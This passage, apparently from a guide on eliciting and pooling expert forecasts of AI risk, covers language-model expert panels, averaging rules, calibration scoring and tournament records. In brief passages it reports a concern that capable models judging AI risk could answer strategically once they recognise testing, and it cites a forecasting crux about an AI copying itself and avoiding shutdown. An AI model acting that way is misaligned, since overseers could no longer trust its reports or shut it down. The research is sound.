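The scale also had a gap between severe and catastrophic financial losses. After a trial run, Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion but left the upper limit for a severe loss at $10 billion. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to choose the category above or below. The three rounds could not correct these problems, because every expert used the same form, and distortions they all shared would look like agreement.

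The ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, because the experts used the same scale for each risk. But the scale suited some kinds of harm badly. For example, none of the ten areas of harm covered harm to AI systems themselves, and experts who had to rate that risk said they struggled to apply the scale. Saeri and colleagues left that risk out of their charts and cautioned that its low rating does not show that the experts thought it unimportant.

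### Panels simulated by language models

Because panels are slow and experts are scarce, several teams have tried using language models as the experts. Lorenz and Fritz give one model five roles, such as a specialist in defending networks or an analyst of criminal groups. In each role, the model reads the same evidence and writes an estimate with reasons. It then acts as facilitator and summarises the answers without names, before returning to each role to revise that role's estimate. The procedure follows Delphi but needs no people once somebody has written the question.

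To check the simulated panel's accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz took the published scores of AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one score at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. This test used only one round, so it measures the models' estimates but not the benefit of Delphi.

The two leading models Lorenz and Fritz tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other scores would have been off by 12 to 20 points. The correlation between estimated and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line match. When they hid the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the correlation mostly vanished, so the panels' estimates drew on prior information about the systems and not just on patterns in the numbers.

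The roles' ranges of plausible values were much worse than their best guesses, containing the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz say these ranges should not be treated as calibrated intervals.

For questions without known answers, the models were compared with human panels. In an earlier SaferAI study, two groups of experts had estimated how much AI systems of different abilities would help an attacker, and their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one group. But because the two groups disagreed so much, a model can agree with one of them and still be badly wrong.

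The models did less well on open-ended numbers and distant dates. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. Under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres for 2050, compared with 120 from the specialists. For 2300, one model's median was 2.6 times the other's. Murray and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their cybersecurity scenario. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts but estimated a smaller effect of AI on quantities such as the number of attackers.

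A simulated panel also has fewer independent opinions than members. In one comparison, first-round estimates from two roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while estimates from the same role played by different models differed by 4.8. After the summary circulated, the roles differed by only 0.5 points, but the models still differed by 4.4. Five roles played by one model are therefore more like one expert asked five times than five experts. A planner who wants a rough idea of the uncertainty should use several models and look at their first answers, because later rounds make the answers more similar.

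The method is strongest at finding faulty questions. On one question about the size of payments to attackers, both models gave far lower figures than the human experts. The written reasons showed that, in most of the roles, the models had averaged over all victims, including those who paid nothing, while the question was meant to cover only those who paid. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Running a human panel again would have taken weeks.

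### AI forecasters and the best humans

Forecasting tournaments are a harder test because nobody knows the outcome when the forecasts are made. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called ForecastBench, which puts the same questions to language models, superforecasters and members of the public. In October 2025, the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best language model at the time, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The leading models had already overtaken the public.

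The institute projected from the rate of improvement that models would catch up with superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4.5, so the gap has probably narrowed and may have closed. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues accepted that language models may match or beat human forecasters in some settings, but added that ForecastBench had not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

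### Why success may not carry over

A good record on questions with known answers is the best available evidence that a forecaster, human or machine, is skilled. But those questions are probably easier than the funder's.

Most of the questions used to test panels resemble something that has happened before. When Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI system's score, the panel could see the scores of up to 22 others and usually only had to place the missing score among them. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden system was better than all the others, so the panel had to estimate beyond the range it had seen. Node B requires the same kind of estimate, because the panel must go from a world with no agreement and no AI researcher to one in which the AI researcher exists.

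The tests also cover only part of the reasoning. SaferAI's experts have to use a benchmark score to estimate the chance that a real attack succeeds. Predicting one benchmark score from others shows that a panel understands benchmarks, but doesn't test whether it can make that estimate. Experiments could partly test this. For example, researchers could ask a panel to predict how much an AI system will help novices with a harmless practice task, then run the trial. Murray and colleagues want to register such predictions in advance.

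Agreement between a language model and human experts is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who formed their views independently. The model is trained on what experts write, so it will probably repeat a mistake that most of them share. Human panels have this problem too, since their members read the same papers, but the overlap is greater for a model trained on nearly all of them.

Finally, AI systems that estimate the risks of AI are in a sense judging themselves. Jackson and colleagues worry that as models become more capable and better at recognising when people are testing them, their answers could become biased or even strategic. A test on harmless benchmark scores would not reveal this, because a model would have no reason to mislead anyone about them. The researchers recommend using simulated panels alongside human experts rather than in place of them.

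The funder can rehearse the node B question with a simulated panel before asking the real one. It runs the question through two or three different models, reads the reasons and checks whether any simulated expert has misunderstood the event, as adviser 5 did. An hour of this might have led the funder to put "with inspection" in bold before the five advisers answered. The funder leaves the models' probabilities out of the average because nobody has yet shown that they are accurate on events like this one.

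## Combining estimates that disagree

After their discussion, the five advisers gave node B probabilities between 0.04 and 0.14. The mean and median are both 0.10, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 0.09, so it matters little which one the funder uses. The choice matters more when the estimates are further apart. Suppose the funder had instead written to three judges who never spoke to each other, and they gave node B probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.25. The grant breaks even when node B's probability is about 0.067, and the usual pooling rules give results on both sides of that.

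### What each rule does to node B

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of judges, and the median is the middle answer. For the geometric mean of odds, the funder converts each probability to odds, multiplies them, takes the root (the cube root for three judges) and converts the result back to a probability:

(1/99 × 1/19 × 1/3)^(1/3) = 0.056, which is a probability of 0.053

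Forecasters sometimes then extremize the pooled estimate, which means moving it away from 50%. They usually do this by raising the pooled odds to a power *a* > 1. The table uses *a* = 1.5.

| Rule | Node B | Joint probability | Expected value of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.10 | 0.03 | +0.5 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.015 | −0.25 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.053 | 0.016 | −0.2 |
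| The same, extremized | 0.013 | 0.004 | −0.8 |

The funder would spend the money only if it used the mean. It should therefore choose a rule before it sees the answers, or it may pick the one that favours the grant.

### The case for each average

The judges' average Brier score always equals the Brier score of their mean answer plus the variance of their answers, so the mean can never do worse than the judges do on average. If no agreement comes, the three judges score 0.022 on average and their mean scores 0.011. The best judge may still do much better than the mean.

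The mean is also the right answer if one of the judges understands the situation and the funder can't tell which. The chance of an agreement is then one third of the sum of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.25. But high answers dominate the mean when an event is unlikely. Here the 0.25 makes up about four fifths of the total, and without it the mean would be 0.03.

The median protects the funder from a careless or eccentric answer. It would still be 0.05 if the highest judge had said 0.9. But using it also loses useful information if that judge knows something the others don't.

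Taking the geometric mean of the odds assumes that the judges are reading the same evidence imperfectly, and that their errors multiply the odds instead of adding to the probability. It also gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose the two governments open formal talks, and everyone agrees that this multiplies the odds of an agreement by four. The geometric mean rises to 0.18 whether the judges update before the funder pools their answers or the funder updates the pooled figure. The arithmetic mean is 0.26 if the judges update first and 0.32 if the funder pools first. Defenders of the arithmetic mean can reply that the news should also change how much weight each judge gets, since some of them expected talks more than others did. The right change in weights removes the discrepancy.

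The geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the lowest judge had said 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the geometric mean would have dropped from 0.053 to 0.012, while the arithmetic mean would hardly have moved. This is a serious drawback for estimates of catastrophe, because those estimates depend so much on the question's format.

The best evidence on pooling comes from a forecasting tournament on world politics that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 events from the tournament and found that an extremized geometric mean of odds was more accurate than several standard rules, including the mean and the median. In 2021, the forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla argued for using the geometric mean of odds by default, partly because it had also done better on resolved questions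 from Metaculus. These questions mostly had answers within months, and none resembled a first agreement between rival powers on a new technology.

### Why extremizing can help

Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2014) gave two reasons for extremizing. First, a judge who is nearly certain can err in only one direction, because the scale ends at 0% and 100%, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. This pull is much weaker for the median and the geometric mean of odds. The second reason applies to all three averages. Judges who each know only part of the evidence are rightly cautious, so any average of their estimates is cautious too.

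Suppose three judges all start from the 0.125 that the funder took from nuclear treaties. Each has a different piece of private information that reduces the odds by a third, so each says 0.087. Any average of their answers is also 0.087, and the funder would spend the money. Someone who knew all three pieces would reduce the odds by a third three times, reach 0.041, and keep the money. But if the judges had all read the same article, 0.087 would be correct and extremizing would be a mistake.

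The amount of extremizing should depend on how much information the judges share. In the IARPA tournament, extremizing helped much less with teams of superforecasters, who had already pooled what they knew. Specialists on AI policy read many of the same papers, and a panel that has been through a discussion round shares even more information.

It is also strange to move the estimate for a rare event away from 50%, since the judges' common starting point at node B is closer to 0.125. With a power of 1.5, moving the judges' mean away from 50% lowers it from 0.103 to 0.038, but moving it away from 0.125 lowers it only to 0.094. This difference determines whether the funder spends its money. Without a record of similar forecasts from which to estimate the power, it seems better not to extremize at all.

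That leaves the mean and the geometric mean. The tournament evidence favours the geometric mean for short-term questions. For node B, the mean seems the safer default, because the judges probably disagree about how governments would react to an AI researcher, and at most one of their accounts can be right. But the result then depends on the judge with the highest estimate. The mean stays above break-even only if that estimate is at least 0.14, so the funder should question that judge again before spending anything.

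### Averaging trees instead of nodes

A funder with several judges can average their probabilities at each node and then multiply the averages, or multiply each judge's probabilities and then average the products. The results can differ a lot, for example when one judge expects rapid change everywhere and another expects little.

| | Node A | Node B, given A | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
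| Judge 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.082 |

The average of the products is 0.082, but the product of the averages is 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.055. The difference is the covariance of the judges' answers, which measures how far a judge who is high at one node tends to be high at the other:

average of products = product of averages + covariance

0.082 = 0.055 + 0.027

The 0.082 for A and B together is correct if each judge is equally likely to be right. The 0.11 at node B gives the judges equal weight, but Judge 1 thought A four times as likely as Judge 2 did, so Judge 1 should have a weight of 0.8 once A happens. That makes node B 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.164. A funder who wants a single tree can use 0.5 for node A and 0.164 for node B, which multiply to 0.082.

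Averaging by node can also make a bad grant look good. If the judges swapped their answers at node B, the node averages would still be 0.5 and 0.11, which multiply to 0.055. But the judges' individual products would be 0.016 and 0.04, which average 0.028. With node C at 0.6, the grant breaks even only if the combined probability for the first two nodes is at least 0.033.

This is a problem for a funder who has recruited a separate panel for each node, because no one has given probabilities for the whole tree. Multiplying the panels' averages assumes that people who give higher probabilities at node A do not also tend to give higher ones at node B. The funder can check this by also asking each member of the node B panel for a rough probability at node A. If members who give higher probabilities at one node tend to do so at the other, the product of the averages is too low.

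### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The choice of average had a large effect on a well-known estimate of the risk from AI. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker, held an essay contest for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund put the chance of a catastrophe at 15% if somebody builds AGI, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an entry by a health economist who writes as Froolow, arrived at 1.6%.

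Froolow asked 42 readers of forums interested in AI risk for probabilities at six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises. Averaging the answers at each step and multiplying gave 18.7%, close to the 23.2% that respondents gave on average when asked directly for the overall probability. Froolow then used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why we see no alien civilisations. A spreadsheet picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, because one low answer makes the product low however high the other five are. The geometric mean of the products' odds was 1.6%.

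Froolow sums up the argument as "means are misleading" and gives the example of a shop that orders trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the human average. He mainly recommends looking at the whole spread of results. If the risk is either very low or very high, a strategy designed for a medium risk might suit neither case, and finding out which case we are in could be worth a lot of money.

In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, Froolow compares this to buying a house in a district where some of the wiring is faulty. If an electrician named Smith did the wiring, the chance of a fire is 50% a year, and otherwise it is 1%. An owner who knows only the 10% average might buy expensive insurance. An owner who finds out who did the wiring will replace it if it was Smith and skip the insurance if it wasn't.

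This is a good argument for finding out about the wiring, but it doesn't make the average wrong for an owner who can't. Several commenters objected to the 1.6% on these grounds. One pointed out that the essay gives a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. These worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, so the total can't be 1.6%.

Another commenter gave the example of a bet that you have either a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, with each equally likely. You gain $80 if you win and lose $20 if you don't. The mean chance is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, so anyone who relied on it would turn down a good bet.

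The comparison with aliens fails for the related reason that it averages counts rather than probabilities. If a coin toss decides whether there are ten billion civilisations or none, the mean of five billion is a poor guide to whether we should expect to see any. The mean of several possible probabilities, however, is itself the probability to bet on.

The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 products was 9.65%. Froolow replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to combine forecasts, which is true, and that either figure matters less than the spread. But each product can combine answers from six different people, so the products are not really forecasts. Keeping each respondent's six answers together gave a geometric mean of 2.3%. Removing outlying answers from the simulation raised its estimate from 1.6% to about 7%. By Froolow's own account, nearly all the respondents thought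 the risk was higher than the 1.6% "community" estimate that the geometric mean of odds produced.

Drawing each step separately, like averaging by node, ignores any correlation between steps. By the essay's own account, the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. If respondents who are worried at one step tend to be worried at the next, multiplying each respondent's own estimates and then averaging the products will give a figure higher than 9.65%.

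The spread of estimates is also hard to interpret. One respondent might think humanity's survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. Another might think the problem is either easy or hopeless, with equal probability. Both would answer 50%, so the survey could not distinguish them, although only the second thinks early research could settle the question. The spread in Froolow's results shows how much 42 people disagree, but it doesn't show that we probably live in a safe world.

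For a decision based on these answers, 9.65% is a better summary than 1.6%. The essay's warning that a single number can obscure two very different situations remains useful.

### Weighting judges by their record

All the averages so far give each judge the same weight. In 1991 Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, proposed weighting judges by how well they answer seed questions, for which the organisers already know the true answers or soon will. His method is called the classical model.

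In most applications, judges estimate quantities. For each seed question, a judge gives a median, a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over many questions, about one true value in 20 should fall below the low value, half below the median, and one in 20 above the high value. The judge's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would miss these targets by at least as much. An information score rewards narrow ranges, so that judges can't do well just by giving very wide ones. The judge's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The pooled answer is a weighted arithmetic mean.

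Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, describe a version for yes-or-no events. The judge sorts events into bins, such as those with a probability of 10 to 20%. If n events go into a bin with midpoint p, and a share s of them happen, the size of the miss is:

2 × n × D(s, p)

D is also the distance measure that the conditional trees study used to score how informative a question is. The organisers add up the misses over all the bins and use a chi-squared distribution to find how often a calibrated judge would do at least as badly. Suppose three judges each put all 40 of their seed events in the 10 to 20% bin.

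| Events that happened | Share | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 40 | 15% | 1.00 |
| 9 of 40 | 22.5% | 0.21 |
| 12 of 40 | 30% | 0.016 |

Errors sharply reduce a judge's weight. A judge with six more events than expected gets about one sixtieth of the weight of a judge who was exactly right. If the best of these three judges had said 0.25 at node B and the worst 0.01, the weighted mean would be 0.21. If those two had swapped answers, it would be 0.02. The outcomes of a few seed events could therefore determine whether the grant goes ahead.

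Cooke had shown that performance weights beat equal weights. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen objected that Cooke had largely tested them on the same seed questions he had used to set them, and that any method that rewards people for past answers will look good on those answers. Clemen left out one seed question at a time, set the weights with the rest and tested them on the missing one. In the 14 studies he checked, he found no statistically significant advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this test is unfair to his method because leaving out a question raises the weight of whoever did badly on it, and the weights are then tested on that question.

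Colson and Cooke (2017) then ran a larger test on 33 studies. They set the weights with 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. On a score that multiplies calibration by information, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would be very unlikely if the methods were equally good. But the gain came from narrower ranges, and performance weights were less well calibrated than equal weights on the questions held back.

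The classical model seems useful for an engineer who needs a narrow range for a quantity and has good seed questions, but it is a poor fit for node B. A common rule of thumb for the yes-or-no version is that each bin needs enough questions for the expected number of events to be at least four. That means 27 questions in the 10 to 20% bin and 80 in the bin below 10%. Nobody has 80 past events that resemble an agreement on AI, and few experts would answer that many questions.

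Scores based on few questions are unreliable. Hanea and Nane calculated two forms of Cooke's score and a new score of their own for people who had answered questions from the IARPA tournament. One person who had answered 13 questions scored 0.94 and 0.98 on the two forms of Cooke's score but 0.21 on the new one. The scores still differed widely for some people who had answered more than 20. The new score compares only the total number of events that happened with the total expected, so a judge whose probabilities are too high in one bin and too low in another can still score well.

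The funder can still use a few seed questions to catch a judge who has misunderstood probabilities altogether. Equal weights are probably safer than using the questions to make finer distinctions between judges.

### Two groups that would not converge

A pooled number also doesn't show how the individual estimates were distributed. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about the risk from AI and paid them to work out why they disagreed. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) call this an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together on the question that divides them.

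The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists, referred by people in the effective altruism movement, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking online and by video. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

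| Median chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Here a catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Most of the small movement in the table did not come from persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

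Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned position left out the concerned group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right. Carlsmith and his critics had the same dispute about which outcome requires a long chain of events.

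The two groups also expected similar technology. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields of mental work. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The typical concerned participant said 2045, and the typical skeptic said 2450. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome, such as a halving of the population, within the next thousand years. Much of the gap for 2100 is therefore a disagreement about speed.

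Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to different starting points. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. In effect, each side had chosen a reference class, and discussing AI could not show which one was right.

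The participants also looked for cruxes, questions about events by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair's estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own colleagues would change their minds. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025, describes the project.

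The study shows that even a well-run discussion can leave the organisers with two clusters of answers and nothing in between. It included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common such deadlocks are.

### When to show two trees

The mean of 0.12% and 20% is 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds is 1.7%. Neither figure describes what a typical member of either group believes. A reader who sees only "10%" would think the panel considers the risk moderate, and would not learn that one group thinks it over 150 times as likely as the other does.

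Showing both trees is worth the extra space when the answers fall into separate groups that lead to different choices. Judge 1's tree gives the funder's grant a joint probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.096 and an expected gain of 3.8 units. Judge 2's gives 0.0024 and an expected loss of 0.88 units. If the funder has to decide today and trusts both judges equally, it should average the two values, which gives a gain of 1.46 units, and make the grant. If it can wait or spend in instalments, it can use the two trees to see that event A is worth watching for, since it would make Judge 1's tree four times as credible as Judge 2's.

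A single tree is enough for the five advisers whose final estimates were between 0.04 and 0.14, with 0.10 at node B and the range written beside it. Only the lowest estimate is below break-even, there is no gap in the middle of the range, and the differences look more like ordinary uncertainty than competing views of how the world works.

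## Checking calibration when outcomes lie years away

The five advisers agree closely enough at node B for the funder to use one tree, but they could all be wrong. Checking their calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and node B will have at most one outcome, so the funder has to test the advisers on other questions and then judge how far the results apply to node B.

### Building a calibration table

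Suppose one adviser has made 100 forecasts about politics and technology, using only four different probabilities, and all the outcomes are known. The funder groups the forecasts by probability and counts how many of the predicted events in each group happened.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
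| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

For a calibrated adviser, the first and last columns would match. This adviser is overconfident, because the events given 10% happened too often and those given 70% or 90% happened too rarely. Most people use many more than four probabilities, so the funder would group them into ranges, such as 5 to 15%, and compare the average forecast in each range with the share of its events that happened.

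The adviser's Brier score is 0.21. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split such a score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

calibration error = sum over groups of (n/N) × (p − s)²

resolution = sum over groups of (n/N) × (s − b)²

uncertainty = b × (1 − b)

Here n is the number of forecasts in a group, N the number in all the groups, p the stated probability, s the share of the group's events that happened, and b the share of all the events that happened. In the example, b is 40 out of 100, and the parts are:

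0.014 − 0.044 + 0.240 = 0.210

The uncertainty depends only on the questions. Anyone who gave 40% to all 100 events would score 0.24. Resolution lowers the score when the adviser separates likely events from unlikely ones, and calibration error raises it when the stated probabilities differ from how often the events happened. Replacing each stated probability with the share in the last column would remove the calibration error but improve the score only to 0.196.

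The split also explains the earlier example of ten events, one of which happened. The forecaster who gave each event 10% had no calibration error and no resolution, so the score of 0.09 came entirely from uncertainty. The sharper forecaster had a calibration error of 0.006 and a resolution of 0.09, which cancelled the uncertainty.

A low Brier score can come from easy questions. The funder should therefore compare advisers only on the same questions, or compare each adviser's score with the uncertainty of the questions they answered.

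### How little twenty forecasts can show

A calibration table needs many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated adviser gives a 10% probability to each of twenty independent events, about two should happen, but the number will vary by luck. The table compares this adviser with one whose 10% events happen 20% of the time.

| Events that happen, out of 20 | Chance if the true rate is 10% | Chance if the true rate is 20% |
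|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1% |
| 1 | 27% | 6% |
| 2 | 29% | 14% |
| 3 | 19% | 21% |
| 4 or more | 13% | 59% |

A funder who rejected anyone with four or more events would lose 13% of the calibrated advisers and keep 41% of those who were wrong by a factor of two. If each adviser made 100 forecasts and the funder rejected anyone with 16 or more events, it would lose 4% of the calibrated advisers and keep 13% of the others.

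The decision at node B depends on an even finer difference, since a probability of 0.10 justifies the grant and 0.05 doesn't. Twenty forecasts are hardly enough to detect that difference. If an adviser's 10% events happen 5% of the time, there is a 74% chance that at most one of the twenty will happen. For a calibrated adviser, the chance is 39%.

These calculations also assume that the events are independent. Twenty forecasts that all depend on the pace of AI progress may succeed or fail together, in which case they provide little more evidence about calibration than a single forecast.

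### The tournament of 2022

The largest test of forecasts about advanced AI so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 questions about AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results.

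On AI, both groups expected less than happened. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
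| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But general progress in language models could easily produce all four, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the results were as closely linked as possible given these figures, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The experts did better on either assumption.

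The superforecasters and the experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

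In each of these cases the domain experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field, and AI happened to be a field that progressed quickly. Or the AI experts may have known something about AI that the superforecasters did not. The tournament covered too few fields to distinguish between these explanations.

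On the resolved questions, experts working in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

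This supports the funder's decision to start node A from a trend and node B from a count of treaties. It also supports asking several advisers, but it doesn't settle whether to combine their estimates by the median or the mean, because the comparison was between combined estimates and those of individuals.

The tournament's organisers had hoped that accuracy on the short-term questions would show whose views on extinction to trust. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The forecasters' records so far therefore don't help a planner judge whether the worried or the unworried are right.

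That doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. Luck strongly affects anyone's score over 38 questions and would partly hide a real correlation. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI. The next large batch of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### Who has been too slow, and who too fast

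Members of LEAP, the institute's regular expert panel, have also underestimated AI. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

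The jump was smaller than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems, and each is worth almost seven percentage points. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts still underestimated the score, but a difference of a few problems is weak evidence that progress is years ahead of their expectations.

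A later LEAP survey, from April and May 2026, asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours for the best model when the survey began. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. More than four fifths of the growth that the median expert expected in 2026 had occurred within three weeks.

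People who already expected rapid progress have a different record. At the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them recruited by the newsletter AI Digest, forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Half of them expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
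|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

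The forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They were too low by almost half for revenue and three times too high for public concern. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that some of the project's staff, who expect especially fast progress, ranked near the top. Those staff members' worst forecasts were on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they predicted too much progress.

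The AI Futures Project also published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimates that progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

One of the scenario's clearest misses was its forecast that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

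The 65% depends on how the predictions are averaged. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven concerned computing power, which grew roughly on schedule. The AI Futures Project prefers to average by category so that computing power doesn't dominate. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as a central forecast from the project's model, but 0.66 times as fast as the project's published graph, which contained an error. The project also graded its own work, and the grades stop at the end of 2025, before the faster results that the funder used at node A.

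These records don't support a general rule that AI forecasts underestimate progress. Broad panels underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, people who expected rapid progress got benchmarks about right, and a scenario built around extremely rapid progress was too fast. Experts don't always overestimate progress in clean energy either, since the earlier study of six energy technologies found that most had become cheaper than forecasters expected.

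The funder should not raise the 0.5 at node A just because experts have underestimated how fast AI would progress. That figure came from measured trends, which already include the progress that surprised the experts, so raising it would count the same evidence twice.

### Overconfidence among national security officials

Node B depends on diplomacy, and the best evidence on how well diplomats and officers judge probabilities comes from a much larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025). It analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries. Most were military officers at staff colleges in NATO countries. Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and gave the chance that each was true.

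Statements the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

The officials did know something, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often. In the Brier split, they had some resolution, but their calibration error outweighed it. If they had made every answer less certain, 96% of the officials would have scored better.

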